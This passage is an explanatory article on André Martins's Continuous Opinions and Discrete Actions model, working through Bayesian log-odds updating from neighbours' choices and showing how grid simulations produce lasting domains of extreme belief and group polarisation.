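# How repeated Bayesian updating from neighbours' choices produces extreme beliefs, and what it explains about group polarisation

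## What does a neighbour's choice tell a Bayesian?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's beliefs change as they influence one another. Researchers choose a rule for how one person's opinion responds to another's, apply it many thousands of times to simulated people, called agents, and see whether the population ends up in agreement, in scattered clusters or in opposed camps. In 2008 André Martins of the University of São Paulo published one such rule, the Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions (CODA) model. Its agents start with mild views and learn only which of two options other agents prefer. They update their beliefs with Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising probabilities in light of new evidence, and most end up almost certain of their view. Social psychologists have found a milder version of this in real groups, whose members often leave a discussion more convinced of the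 view they already leaned towards. How much the model explains about such groups depends on the details of a single update, in which one person observes one neighbour's choice.

### One observation, worked through

Suppose a mother is choosing between two schools, A and B, and is 55% sure that A is better. She then hears that a neighbour has picked A, but not why. Her 55% is a probability in the Bayesian sense, a measure of how strongly she believes something. *An Opinion Dynamics Model for the Diffusion of Innovations* (2008), which applies CODA to the spread of new products, explicitly interprets its probabilities this way. Statisticians call her belief before the news the prior and her belief after it the posterior.

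To update her prior, she needs an estimate of how often neighbours choose correctly. Suppose she thinks they pick the better school 70% of the time, whichever school that is. In 1,000 decisions that look the same to her as this one, she would expect A to be better in 550, and the neighbour to pick A in 385 of those. B would be better in the other 450, and the neighbour would pick A by mistake in 135 of those. The neighbour picks A 520 times in total, and A is better in 385 of them, so her belief in A rises to 74%. If the neighbour had picked B, she would look at the other 480 cases. A is better in 165 of those, so her belief in A would have fallen to about 34% and she would have chosen B.

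Counting gives the right answer, but the pattern is easier to see in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 in favour, which has a 7/12 chance of winning. The mother's 55% gives odds of 55 to 45, or 11/9. Updating also uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if A is better than if B is. Here it is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3.

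In general, let p be the probability an observer gives to A being better. Let α be the probability, as she sees it, that the neighbour picks A if A is better, and β the probability that the neighbour picks B if B is better. Bayes' rule gives her two posteriors after she sees the neighbour pick A:

P(A better | neighbour picks A) = pα / P(neighbour picks A)

P(B better | neighbour picks A) = (1 − p)(1 − β) / P(neighbour picks A)

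The denominators are the same, so dividing the upper line by the lower removes them:

new odds = p/(1 − p) × α/(1 − β)

This is Bayes' rule in odds form, which multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. For the mother it gives odds of 11/9 × 7/3 = 77/27, or a probability of 77/104, the same 74%. When the neighbour picks B, the multiplier is (1 − α)/β, here 3/7, so the mother's odds fall to 11/21 and her probability to 11/32, or 34%.

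Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds, l = ln(p/(1 − p)), are zero for someone undecided, positive for someone who leans to A and negative for someone who leans to B. At 55% they are 0.20 and at 45% they are −0.20. Seeing the neighbour pick A adds ln(α/(1 − β)) to l, and seeing the neighbour pick B subtracts ln(β/(1 − α)). If the observer thinks neighbours equally reliable either way, so that α = β, the two steps have the same size:

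ν = ln(α/(1 − α))

In the basic CODA update, an agent adds ν to l when a neighbour picks A and subtracts ν when a neighbour picks B. The agent then chooses A if l is positive and B if l is negative. With α = 0.7, ν is 0.847, so the mother's l goes from 0.20 to 1.05 if her neighbour picks A, or to −0.65 if the neighbour picks B.

On the log-odds scale, the same evidence moves everybody the same distance. Someone who was already 95% sure of A and sees a neighbour pick it rises only to 97.8%, a gain of less than three percentage points against the mother's nineteen, yet both have moved by 0.847 in log-odds. Log-odds also have no upper or lower limit. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of the log-odds form, gives the example of an undecided person who receives five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The person's probability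 rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%, in shrinking steps, while the log-odds rise in equal steps. A neighbour with α = 2/3 supplies equally strong evidence. The example assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and whether that holds for repeated looks at the same neighbours is a separate question.

Dividing l by ν and rounding up gives the number of contrary observations needed to change an agent's choice. For the mother, l/ν is a quarter, so one observation is enough. For a person who is 95% sure, it is about three and a half, so four are needed. A single dissenter will change an agent's choice if p < α. At α = 0.7, anyone less than 70% sure of A will switch after seeing one neighbour choose B.

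All of this depends on α, which is the observer's assumption about the neighbour and may be quite wrong. The table shows what the mother's 55% becomes after one observation, for several values of α.

| α | ν | Belief in A if the neighbour picks A | Belief in A if the neighbour picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 74% | 34% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 92% | 12% |

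At 0.5 the neighbour's choice is no more informative than a coin toss, so the step is zero. Below 0.5 the step is negative, and the observer becomes a contrarian whose belief moves away from whatever the neighbour picks.

Equal reliability is also a simplification, and a poor one for some choices. People may be slow to buy a new gadget, for example. Perhaps 40% of neighbours would buy it if it were better than the old kind, and 5% would buy it if it were not, so that α = 0.40 and β = 0.95. A purchase then adds ln(0.40/0.05), about 2.08, to an observer's log-odds that the gadget is better, while a neighbour who has not bought it subtracts ln(0.95/0.60), about 0.46, so one buyer outweighs four non-buyers. *An Opinion Dynamics Model for the Diffusion of Innovations* uses unequal steps of this form.

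### What the choice hides

In the CODA model, agents see their neighbours' choices but not the probabilities behind them (Martins 2008, *Mobility and Social Network Effects on Extremist Opinions*). A neighbour who is 51% sure of A and one who is 99.9% sure both choose A, so an observer can't tell them apart.

Suppose the neighbour began undecided and formed her view on evidence independent of the mother's. Her log-odds then sum up the weight of that evidence, and a mother who could see them should add them to her own. She would add 0.04 if the neighbour were 51% sure and 6.9 if the neighbour were 99.9% sure. If she sees only the choice, she adds 0.847 in both cases, which is far too much at 51% and far too little at 99.9%. Setting α at 0.7 means assuming that the people she might be looking at are, on average, 70% sure of their choices and right about 70% of the time.

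Two nearly undecided people can also make each other much more confident just by seeing each other's choices. Suppose two neighbours are each 51% sure of A. Both pick A, each sees the other's choice, and each becomes 71% sure. If they had shared their probabilities instead, both would have ended at 52%, again assuming separate evidence.

Much of opinion dynamics uses averaging models, in which agents see one another's opinions as numbers and move towards them. Two people who are 55% and 65% sure of A might settle at 60%. Under the CODA update, each sees only that the other chose A, and they move to 74% and 81%, so both end up surer than either was at the start.

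Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in their review *Opinion dynamics*, call the kind of movement seen in CODA directional updating, in which an opinion shifts towards the side the message is on, wherever the opinion stood before. They point out that a person who receives a message identical to her own opinion moves further in that direction, whereas under averaging she would stay where she is.

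Votes in a two-way referendum and purchases show what people chose but not how strongly they favoured it. Conversation can show more, since people can say "probably" or "I'm not sure", though Martins (2008), in *A Bayesian Framework for Opinion Updates*, replies that everyday language is much less precise than the exact figures agents exchange in averaging models. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026) offers a more recent argument from game theory, analysing speakers who want to persuade and listeners who know it. Such speakers cannot credibly report exact opinions, because listeners allow for exaggeration, so their messages reveal only the interval in which an opinion falls. When the urge to exaggerate is strong, the message is reduced to for or against, while private opinions stay as graded as before. This gives CODA's yes-or-no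 signal a justification it previously lacked. It does not support the rest of the model, however, because opinions still cluster but extremism does not arise in the version of repeated updating that Munif and colleagues build on it.

### Why Martins wanted a new model

When Martins circulated the preprint of *Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions in Opinion Dynamics Problems* (2008) in 2007, two families of model were in use, and neither could show moderate people turning into extremists.

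In one family of models, opinions are binary. The simplest is the voter model, which Sîrbu, Loreto and colleagues (2016), in *Opinion dynamics*, trace to work on competition between species. At each step, a randomly chosen agent copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. An agent with three like-minded neighbours and one dissenter has a one-in-four chance of switching when its turn comes, however long it has held its opinion. The model therefore cannot represent an agent that is very sure. Modellers who wanted extremists had to add "inflexible" agents, whose opinions are fixed by assumption.

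In the other family of models, opinions are numbers on a scale and agents average them. Often, as in bounded confidence models, agents ignore anyone whose number is too far from their own. Opinions can be extreme, but averaging only draws them together or leaves them unchanged, so nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme person at the start. Martins thought these models were good for studying how extremism spreads once it exists, but no help in explaining where it comes from.

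Agents in CODA make a visible choice, as in the binary models, but each also has an underlying log-odds l. An agent whose neighbours have mostly agreed with it has an l further from zero and takes longer to change its choice. In the first simulations, Martins drew every agent's starting probability from between 40% and 60% and set α to 0.7. The starting log-odds were therefore at most about 0.41 in either direction, less than half a step, so a single contrary neighbour could have reversed any agent's initial choice. Extremists still appeared, through steady drift as agents kept updating.

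Notation varies between the papers. In *A Bayesian Framework for Opinion Updates*, ν stands for the log-odds, α for the step and a for the reliability of a neighbour, while in the paper on mobility the step is a. A second model has the same name. *Continuous opinions and discrete actions in social networks* (2016) keeps Martins's split between private opinion and public act but replaces Bayes' rule with a form of averaging, in which a neighbour's act has a weight of p(1 − p) and so has less effect as an agent nears certainty. The two rules nearly coincide at α = 2/3 for an agent who thinks A very unlikely and sees a neighbour choose it.

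### Confidence, group polarisation and bipolarisation

People use "extreme" and "polarised" for several different things, and a model that produces one of them has not thereby produced the others.

Confidence here means how far one person's p is from 50% at a given time. Martins (2020), in *Extremism definitions in opinion dynamics models*, observes that modellers have variously defined extremists by the strength of their opinion, by their position at the end of a range and by their unwillingness to change, and that a person can be extreme by one definition but not another. In the basic CODA update, for example, two people who are equally confident can differ in how much disagreement it takes to change their choice. Suppose both are 90% sure of A. If one assumes that neighbours are right 70% of the time, three dissenters will change her choice. If the other assumes 55%, it takes eleven.

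*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) defines group polarisation as the movement of a deliberating group's members towards a more extreme point in the direction they already leaned. In one of its examples, a group of residents, most of them tentatively in favour of stricter gun control, meets after a school shooting and comes away keen on it. The group has polarised even if none of them is close to certain. A group whose members arrive 99% sure and leave 95% sure has moved in the opposite direction, though its members are still very confident.

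Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing*, describe bipolarisation as a split in which increasingly antagonistic groups develop and their differences widen while the middle of the opinion range empties. Political scientists usually mean something close to this by "polarisation", while psychologists often mean the shift of one group, which has caused a fair amount of misunderstanding.

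The mother's arithmetic is enough to tell the two apart. If ten people are each 55% sure of A and each sees one of the others choose A, all ten move to 74%, and the group has polarised in Sunstein's sense without dividing. If instead five people start at 55% and five at 45%, and each sees only a choice made by someone in their own five, the first five move to 74% and the others to 26%. The group's average is still 50%, but the gap between the halves has grown from 10 to 48 percentage points.

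## Why does agreement drive belief towards certainty, and what sets the pace?

The ten people in that last example each looked at one neighbour, once. In the CODA model people keep looking, and each look adds a step to an agent's log-odds or subtracts one, so the log-odds follow what Martins calls a biased random walk. The bias is easiest to see when the neighbours never change their choices. Suppose a share q of an agent's neighbours choose A, and the agent looks at one of them at random each time.

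### Drift and chance

Each look raises the agent's log-odds by ν with probability q and lowers them by ν with probability 1 − q. The average change per look, the drift, is

qν − (1 − q)ν = (2q − 1)ν

Single looks scatter around this average. Every change has size ν, so its square is always ν², and the variance is ν² less the square of the drift:

ν² − (2q − 1)²ν² = 4q(1 − q)ν²

If three of an agent's four neighbours choose A, the drift is ν/2 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.87ν. Martins gives these figures for an agent on the straight edge of a like-minded group. If all four choose A, the drift is ν and the standard deviation is zero.

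Over n looks, the drift adds up n times. The variance does too, so the standard deviation grows only with √n, as lucky and unlucky looks partly cancel. With three neighbours in four choosing A, an agent who starts undecided will be six steps towards A after 12 looks, give or take three, and a run of bad luck could still have left it undecided. After 1,200 looks it will be 600 steps towards A, give or take 30, and no plausible run of luck could have kept it undecided.

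The smaller the majority, the more looks it takes for the average distance to reach twice the standard deviation. The number of looks is 16q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)², which is 12 for a 75% majority, 96 for a 60% majority and about 10,000 for a 51% majority. The step size doesn't affect this number, because it multiplies the average distance and the standard deviation equally.

If the neighbours are split evenly, the drift is zero, but after 100 looks chance alone will typically have moved an agent about eight steps from undecided, on one side or the other. At α = 0.7 that makes it 99.9% sure, so the basic update can produce near-certainty without any majority to agree with. A majority adds a steady drift in one direction, which makes the agent less and less likely to change its choice, whereas an agent with divided neighbours will sooner or later move back past undecided and change its choice.

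### Why agreement lasts

Real neighbours also update their beliefs by watching others. Take two agents who see only each other. If both choose A, each moves a step further towards A at every look, so neither ever switches. If they disagree, each look moves the observer a step closer to switching. Suppose one is three and a half steps towards A and the other half a step towards B. The B-chooser will switch at its first look, but the A-chooser needs four. If each look is equally likely to be either agent's, the A-chooser switches first only if it takes the first four looks, which has a probability of one in 16. Once either switches, the two agree, and from then on both move away from zero.

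There is one exception. Munif, Couthures and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds*, prove that two opposed agents who update at the same instant can keep swapping choices forever. Their proof uses a different opinion rule, but CODA agents who are equally close to switching would do the same. The swapping depends on simultaneous updates, so it ends when agents take turns at random.

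In larger groups some dissenters usually remain, but they are less likely to change a strong opinion. For the agent with three neighbours in four choosing A, let c be the chance that it ever falls one step below its current level. This happens if the next look is contrary, which has probability 1/4, or if the next look agrees and the agent then loses two steps, which has probability (3/4)c². So c = 1/4 + (3/4)c², which gives c = 1/3. Losing k steps means losing one step k times, so it has probability (1/3)^k. An agent whom one dissenter could turn has a one-in-three chance of ever switching. The chance is under 4% with three steps to lose and one in 59,049 with ten.

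Agreement strengthens agents' beliefs, and agents with stronger beliefs switch choices less often. Their neighbours therefore keep seeing agreement, which strengthens the neighbours' beliefs in turn.

In a group where everyone sees everyone else's choice, the loop favours the majority. Suppose six people out of eleven choose A. A B-chooser sees six A's among the ten others and drifts towards A by 0.2ν per look. An A-chooser sees five of each and doesn't drift. Once one B-chooser has switched, the A-choosers see six A's among ten and also begin to drift towards A, while the remaining B-choosers see seven. Martins uses this argument to explain why a small majority keeps growing when simulated agents move about enough to meet everybody.

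The initial majority tends to win, but this isn't guaranteed. If everyone starts within one step of switching, the outcome depends largely on chance in the first few observations, and in a group of eleven split six to five, the five may win. The averaging variant of CODA in *Continuous opinions and discrete actions in social networks* removes this randomness because each agent takes in all its neighbours' choices at once, and the initial majority in a fully connected group provably always wins. Munif and colleagues also average over neighbours, and they find the exact condition for a group to keep its shared choice whatever outsiders do. With two options and a switching point midway between them, every member must give at least half its attention to other members.

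These two variants also help show where the certainty comes from. In both, groups lock in their choices much as CODA groups do, but confidence has a limit. In the 2016 variant, an agent with three in four neighbours choosing A settles at 75%. A CODA agent with the same neighbours passes 75%, then 99%, and keeps going, because each look adds a full step however many came before. Seeing only choices, and remembering them, is enough to make agreement last, but beliefs move towards certainty because the Bayesian update counts every look as further evidence.

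A minority that starts out sure of itself can also resist the majority. Martins and Galam (2012), in *The building up of individual inflexibility in opinion dynamics*, simulated 10,000 agents who had no fixed neighbours and met in random groups of three. At the start, 30% of agents supported A. Ordinary agents began half a step from switching, but some of A's supporters began about 50 steps away. In one version, each agent counted its own choice among the three votes. When 40% of A's supporters began about 50 steps away, the whole population came to support B. When 95% did, they kept supporting A and moved from about 50 steps from switching to about 100.

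An agent that counts its own vote gains one step towards certainty from itself and an average of 2(2q − 1) from the other two voters, where q is now the share of the population on its side. The total drift is 4q − 1, which is positive whenever q is above a quarter, so a camp with 28% of the population can grow more certain while outnumbered by more than two to one. If agents don't count their own votes, the drift is 4q − 2 and a camp needs more than half the population to grow more certain. Every run of that version ended in agreement, sometimes on the view of a 40% minority that held it strongly. Martins and Galam grant that one's own opinion is not new information, but they kept the version that counts it because psychologists have found that people change their minds slowly.

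### From 55% to 99%

How quickly an agent nears certainty depends on how far its log-odds must move and how much each agreeing neighbour adds. The mother, at 55%, has log-odds of ln(11/9), and 99% corresponds to ln 99, so she must gain ln 81, or about 4.39. At α = 0.7 each agreeing neighbour adds 0.847, so five bring her to 98.8% and a sixth takes her past 99%. At α = 0.51 each adds 0.04 and she needs 110 neighbours. At α = 0.501 she needs about 1,100.

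When α is near 0.5, each step in log-odds is roughly four times the amount by which α exceeds 0.5, so cutting that excess to a tenth means a person needs about ten times as many observations to reach the same belief. She also needs more observations when some neighbours disagree. Compared with unanimous agreement, she needs on average twice as many if three in four neighbours agree, and five times as many if six in ten do.

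| α | ν | Looks from 55% to 99% if all neighbours agree | If three in four agree (average) | If six in ten agree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 22 | 44 | 110 |
| 0.51 | 0.040 | 110 | 220 | 550 |
| 0.501 | 0.0040 | about 1,100 | about 2,200 | about 5,500 |

The model's steps have no fixed length in time, so the number of days this takes depends on how often people notice one another's choices. If everyone agreed and each person noticed one choice a day, someone with α = 0.7 would be 99% sure within a week, and someone with α = 0.501 in about three years.

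The process does not slow down when an agent reaches 99% certainty. Once the choices around an agent have settled, Martins notes, doubling the number of times it observes its neighbours roughly doubles its distance from switching. His first simulations left many agents about 800 steps from switching. At α = 0.7, Martins calculates, such an agent gives the other option a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁹⁵, a degree of certainty no one has ever had grounds for. At α = 0.51 the probability is about 10⁻¹⁴, and at α = 0.501 it is just under 4%.

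It takes as many contrary observations to undo a belief as it took agreeing ones to build it. Suppose the mother sees 100 neighbours choose A, at α = 0.7, and then everyone changes and she sees only B. After 94 observations of B she is still more than 99% sure of A, and after seven more she switches. Someone who could see only her choice would notice no change until the 101st observation of B, and someone who asked her for a probability would notice little before the 95th.

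### What the step size does not control

The number of steps, 800, doesn't depend on ν. If an agent's position is measured in steps from flipping, l/ν, every look moves it by exactly one, and the agent's choice depends only on which side of zero it is. So two populations that start at the same distances in steps, and whose members look at one another in the same order, will always make the same choices, even if one assumes α = 0.9 and the other α = 0.501. Only the probabilities behind the choices differ. *The Importance of Disagreeing* (Martins and Kuba, 2009) reports every opinion in steps and doesn't give the step size a value.

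People start out 55% or 60% sure, and ν determines how many steps that is from flipping. At α = 0.7, an agent who is 60% sure is half a step from flipping. At α = 0.51 the same agent is ten steps away, and at α = 0.501 about a hundred. Martins and Kuba avoid this problem by starting every agent within one step of zero, which in effect assumes that people with weaker signals also start with weaker opinions. Martins's comparison of the 800-step agent across three values of α rests on the same assumption. If he had kept the starting range of 40% to 60% and set α at 0.501, most agents would have begun dozens of steps from flipping, and the early part of the simulation would have been quite different.

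Weak signals, then, make initial views harder to overturn. Take someone who is 60% sure of A when three in four of her neighbours choose B. At α = 0.7 she switches to B once she has seen one more B-chooser than A-choosers. At α = 0.51 she needs to see eleven more, which takes 22 looks on average. If three in four neighbours choose A instead, her chance of ever switching to B is one in three at α = 0.7, but (1/3)¹¹, or one in 177,147, at α = 0.51.

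A high α therefore brings agents to near-certainty quickly, but an early chance encounter may have determined which choice they become certain about. With a low α, confidence builds slowly, and agents keep their initial views unless a lasting majority gradually changes their minds. In a large, fully mixed group that starts with 60% on one side, a low α makes the final outcome more predictable, because the majority has time to influence the minority steadily before chance has much effect.

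### When the two choices carry different weight

When α and β differ, as they did for the new gadget, so do the two steps. Call the step up a and the step down b. The drift becomes

qa − (1 − q)b

and the variance q(1 − q)(a + b)², which reduces to the earlier formula when both steps equal ν. The drift is zero when q = b/(a + b), and that need no longer be one half.

For the gadget, a was 2.08 and b was 0.46, so the break-even share is 18%. In a street where a quarter of households own the gadget, a non-owner's log-odds rise by 0.17 per look on average, and she will eventually want one even though most of her neighbours don't have one. Where a tenth own it, her log-odds fall by 0.21 per look on average. Multiplying a, b and every starting opinion by the same number changes no one's choices, so the dynamics depend on the ratio b/a and on the starting opinions measured in steps.

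Modellers have found a use for this in the spread of new products. According to *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026), a review of models of collective change, they have applied CODA and its extensions both to innovation diffusion and to competition between two firms. In *An Opinion Dynamics Model for the Diffusion of Innovations*, Martins, Pereira and Vicente start from the fact that someone without the product may simply never have tried it. They let ρ be the share of people who have. A buyer must have tried the product, so a stays as it was. For a non-buyer the weight becomes

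b = ln[(1 − ρ(1 − β)) / (1 − ρα)]

With α = β = 0.7, b is zero when nobody has tried the product, 0.04 when a tenth of people have, 0.27 when half have and 0.85 when everyone has. The break-even share of owners rises from zero to 5%, 24% and 50%. A few owners can therefore persuade their neighbours while a product is new, but once everyone has had time to try it, each household without one counts as much against it as an owner counts for it.

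Martins and his co-authors assumed that ρ rises steadily over a "novelty period" and ran the model on a grid in which each agent has four neighbours. A non-buyer next to one buyer has q = 1/4, so the buyers' territory expands only while the break-even share is below a quarter, that is, while b < a/3. After about half the novelty period, the non-buyers along a straight front start to become more convinced of their choice, and the front stops moving. A longer novelty period therefore gives a larger final share of buyers. Scattering the first buyers at random spread the product faster than clustering them, but the launch could fail completely if the novelty period was short. Clustered buyers at least kept one another convinced.

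*An Opinion Dynamics Model for the Diffusion of Innovations* also compares its model with data on keyhole gallbladder surgery in Denmark, which two of the country's 59 hospitals had adopted by January 1991 and 58 had by 1998. Marketing textbooks usually describe adoption times with a bell curve, but the Danish data had more late adopters than a bell curve predicts, and the model reproduces that long tail. The match is weak evidence for the Bayesian update in particular, because the modellers chose the novelty period, the share of first adopters and the network to get a good fit. They call the comparison non-rigorous and accept that a whole family of models could produce the same pattern.

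The survey *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) describes a simpler rule, imitation, as the most common decision rule in agent-based models of adoption. Typically, an agent may adopt once the share of adopters in the market passes a threshold. In the long run a CODA agent behaves a little like this, with b/(a + b) as its threshold. But the CODA agent's threshold rises as the product ages, and the agent responds late if it has spent a long time among non-buyers.

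Unequal steps can also represent someone who suspects that her neighbours copy her. In the model in Martins (2012), *Discrete Opinion models as a limit case of the CODA model*, an agent's estimate of a neighbour's reliability depends on the agent's own choice. Suppose a woman who has picked A thinks her choice influences a neighbour, who would pick A 80% of the time if A were better but B only 60% of the time if B were better. A neighbour who agrees adds ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 to her log-odds for A, and one who disagrees subtracts ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. Her confidence grows only if more than 61% of her neighbours agree with her. If they all do, her log-odds still grow without limit, but she needs seven looks instead of six to go from 55% to 99%.

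The effect grows with the strength of the suspicion. If an agreement carries a hundredth of the weight of a disagreement, one dissenter cancels out a hundred supporters. As the ratio approaches zero, agreement stops mattering, any dissenter can change a moderate agent's choice, and CODA becomes the voter model.

### Agents who learn nothing, or the opposite

An agent with α = 0.5 has no drift, whatever the value of q. Its choice still influences agents who think it informative, because they keep counting it as evidence.

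For a contrarian, whose α is below 0.5, the drift (2q − 1)ν points away from the majority. Two contrarians who disagree strengthen each other's beliefs just as two ordinary agents do by agreeing. A contrarian paired with an ordinary agent never settles. If both start half a step towards A and take turns, ordinary agent first, the ordinary agent moves towards the contrarian's choice each time, while the contrarian moves away from the ordinary agent's. After six looks each, both beliefs are back at their starting points.

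Martins and Kuba add contrarians to a large group in which each agent responds to the average choice of everyone else. If contrarians make up a share c, less than half, the ordinary agents gather on one side and the contrarians on the other, so the majority ends at 1 − c whatever its initial size. Every agent is then on the side it prefers, and its opinion still drifts towards the extreme, but at only (1 − 2c) times the normal step. With 10% contrarians, that is 0.8ν per look instead of ν.

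When Martins and Kuba simulated agents on a grid, the spread of opinions was indeed smallest at around 50% contrarians, but it was still about half its greatest value, and it rose again above 50%. When every agent was a contrarian with four neighbours, the choices formed a chessboard pattern. Each agent's neighbours had all made the opposite choice, and the agent grew steadily surer that they were wrong.

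## How do neighbouring groups become certain of opposite answers?

A CODA population usually ends up agreeing when everyone can see everyone else's choice, but most people see only a few others. In his first CODA paper, Martins gave each agent four neighbours on a grid. Both options survived, and a large share of each option's supporters came to consider the other option practically impossible.

### The 2008 simulation

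The 2,500 agents sat on a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrapped around, so every agent had four neighbours. Their starting beliefs were mild, between 40% and 60% but never between 49% and 51%, so about half the agents leaned each way and none was undecided. With α at 0.7, the program repeatedly picked an agent and one of its neighbours at random, then moved the agent's belief one step towards the neighbour's choice.

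The voter model pairs agents in the same way, and the two models give the same result the first time an agent looks at a neighbour. Every agent starts between 0.05 and 0.48 steps from flipping, so one look is enough to make it match its neighbour's choice. The models first differ at the second look, because an agent that already agreed with its first neighbour is now more than one step from flipping. It needs two contrary looks to change its choice, while an agent that has just switched needs only one.

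In the voter model, agents keep copying their neighbours, and Sîrbu and colleagues note that on any finite grid they all end up with the same opinion. CODA agents remember what they have observed, so when patches of agreement form by chance in the first few observations, their members become harder to turn and the patches last. Martins showed the grid after an average of 4, 8, 20, 80, 400 and 800 observations per agent. It had divided into domains, which are connected regions whose members all make the same choice. These stayed fairly stable, although a few agents still switched long after the domains had formed.

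After 2,000,000 updates, or an average of 800 looks per agent, Martins measured how many steps each agent was from flipping. Many agents on both sides were about 800 steps away. An agent in the interior of a domain has four neighbours who agree with it, so each look moves it one step further from flipping. An agent that has spent nearly the whole run there has therefore gained about as many steps as it has had looks. The program picked agents at random, so some had more looks than others, which by itself spreads the peak near 800 by about 28 steps either way.

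These agents give the other option a probability of about 10⁻²⁹⁵ at α = 0.7, about 10⁻¹⁴ at α = 0.51 and just under 4% at α = 0.501. Changing their minds is equally hard in each case, because all four of an agent's neighbours would have to switch sides and stay there for as long as the whole simulation had lasted.

### Borders and corners

An agent at the edge of a domain has some neighbours who disagree with it, and how many depends on the shape of the edge. On a straight border, three neighbours agree with the agent and one disagrees, which gives a drift of ν/2. At a corner, two agree and two disagree.

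| Neighbours who agree | Position | Average gain per look, in steps | Typical distance from flipping after 800 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | interior of a domain | 1 | about 800 |
| 3 of 4 | straight border | ½ | about 400 |
| 2 of 4 | corner | 0 | 20 or 30, on either side |
| 1 of 4 | a spur into the other domain | −½ | has already flipped |

An agent's chance of ever flipping can be worked out like a gambler's chance of going broke. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, considers a gambler who wins or loses one dollar on each bet. If his probability q of winning a bet is above one half, his chance of ever losing a stake of n dollars is ((1 − q)/q)ⁿ. If q is one half or less, he is certain to go broke eventually.

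An agent moves one step further from flipping each time it sees a neighbour who agrees with it, and one step closer each time it sees one who disagrees. On a straight border, the probability q of seeing a neighbour who agrees is 3/4. If the neighbours keep their choices, an agent n steps from flipping has a (1/3)ⁿ chance of ever doing so. After a dozen looks, a border agent is typically six steps away, and its chance of flipping is one in 729. After 800 looks, it is about 400 steps away, and the chance is about 10⁻¹⁹¹.

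At a corner q is one half, so the agent is certain to flip eventually. The wait can be very long, because the average wait in a fair game is infinite, as Sigman points out. Some corner agents flip after a few looks and others only after thousands.

On the real grid, agents' neighbours do change their choices, which alters the agents' own odds of switching. Suppose a corner agent of an A domain switches to B. The two A-choosers next to it on the domain's edges each lose an A neighbour, so they become corner agents themselves and stop drifting. A domain can therefore wear away from its corners. But if the switch happens after 800 looks, those two agents are already about 400 steps from flipping, and a walk without drift typically needs some 350,000 further looks to cover that distance. The edges therefore move easily at the start and hardly at all later. A straight border that runs all the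 way round the wrapped grid has no corners, so it can't wear away like this.

Under averaging, a group keeps its choice permanently if its members give at least half their attention to one another. According to *Continuous opinions and discrete actions in social networks*, the smallest such group on a square grid is a block of four. If the agents are Bayesian, the block is not guaranteed to keep its choice. Each member of an isolated block of four has two neighbours who agree with it and two who disagree, so sooner or later one member will switch by chance. The two members beside it then have only one neighbour each who agrees with them, and they drift towards switching.

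### Pairs, diagonals and long-range links

One run on one grid is weak evidence, but Martins varied the set-up a good deal. In the same paper he tried the Sznajd rule, in which the program picks two neighbouring agents and, if they agree, moves all six of their other neighbours a step towards the shared choice. If they disagree, nothing happens. Domains formed much faster, because each agreeing pair updates six agents at once, and they were as lasting as before. After 300,000 updates the most extreme positions were again the most common.

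Little changed because an agent on a straight border can hear from seven pairs on its own side and three on the other, a ratio close to the three to one for single neighbours. At a corner, four pairs support the agent's choice and six oppose it, so the agent drifts towards switching and the domain's outline gets smoother.

In *Mobility and Social Network Effects on Extremist Opinions*, Martins ran a larger set of tests on a grid of 64 by 64 agents, all starting within one step of flipping. He averaged 20 runs of 2,000,000 updates, or about 488 per agent. With four neighbours each, the extreme peaks were about 500 steps from flipping. When he divided each agent's distance by the number of updates and ran the simulation for longer, the distribution narrowed towards five spikes. These match the table, with two spikes for the interiors, two for the straight borders and one in the middle for the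 corners.

Adding the four diagonal neighbours made surprisingly little difference. A border agent then has five allies and three opponents, so it gains only a quarter of a step per look on average, and from ten steps away its chance of ever flipping is 0.6% instead of about 0.0017%. Inside a domain, all eight neighbours agree, so belief grows by a full step per look.

Martins also gave every agent two extra neighbours who never changed their minds, one for A and one for B, as if everyone read one newspaper from each side. An interior agent now sees agreement five times in six. It should gain two-thirds of a step per look, or about 325 steps over the run, and Martins found the peaks at around 300. At α = 0.7, an agent 300 steps away gives the other option a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁰. Always hearing from both sides slowed the growth of certainty by about a third but did not stop it.

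Rewiring had more effect. Martins replaced each link, with probability λ, by a link to a random agent, which gives agents some distant contacts and weakens the local patches. The number of extremists fell as λ rose, but the extreme peaks were hard to remove. With eight neighbours and λ around 0.3, some of the most extreme beliefs were replaced by weaker but still extreme ones, and moderates did not become more common.

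When he rewired every link, so that each agent had an average of eight neighbours anywhere in the population, most agents settled on one choice. A small minority kept to the other choice and also grew more certain. This minority remained after 50,000,000 updates, or about 12,000 per agent.

Domains can also form when agents have more than two options. Martins (2019), in *Discrete Opinion Dynamics with M choices*, gave agents four, six, eight or ten options on a 50 by 50 grid, this time without wrapped edges, and let them see neighbours up to one, two or three links away. Each agent began with random weights on the options and looked at a neighbour's choice about 50 times. Domains formed in every set-up, and they were larger when agents could see further and smaller when there were more options.

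Extreme beliefs were rarer with ten options than with four, but some agents choosing among ten were still more than 50 steps from giving up their choice. A local majority takes longer to appear with ten options, and 50 looks is a short run, so extreme beliefs may have been rarer partly because they had little time to develop.

When agents allow for their own influence on their neighbours, the pattern of domains changes more than it does under most changes to the network. The domains become larger, and Martins found that strong beliefs within them are less extreme but more widely shared.

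### Agents who move

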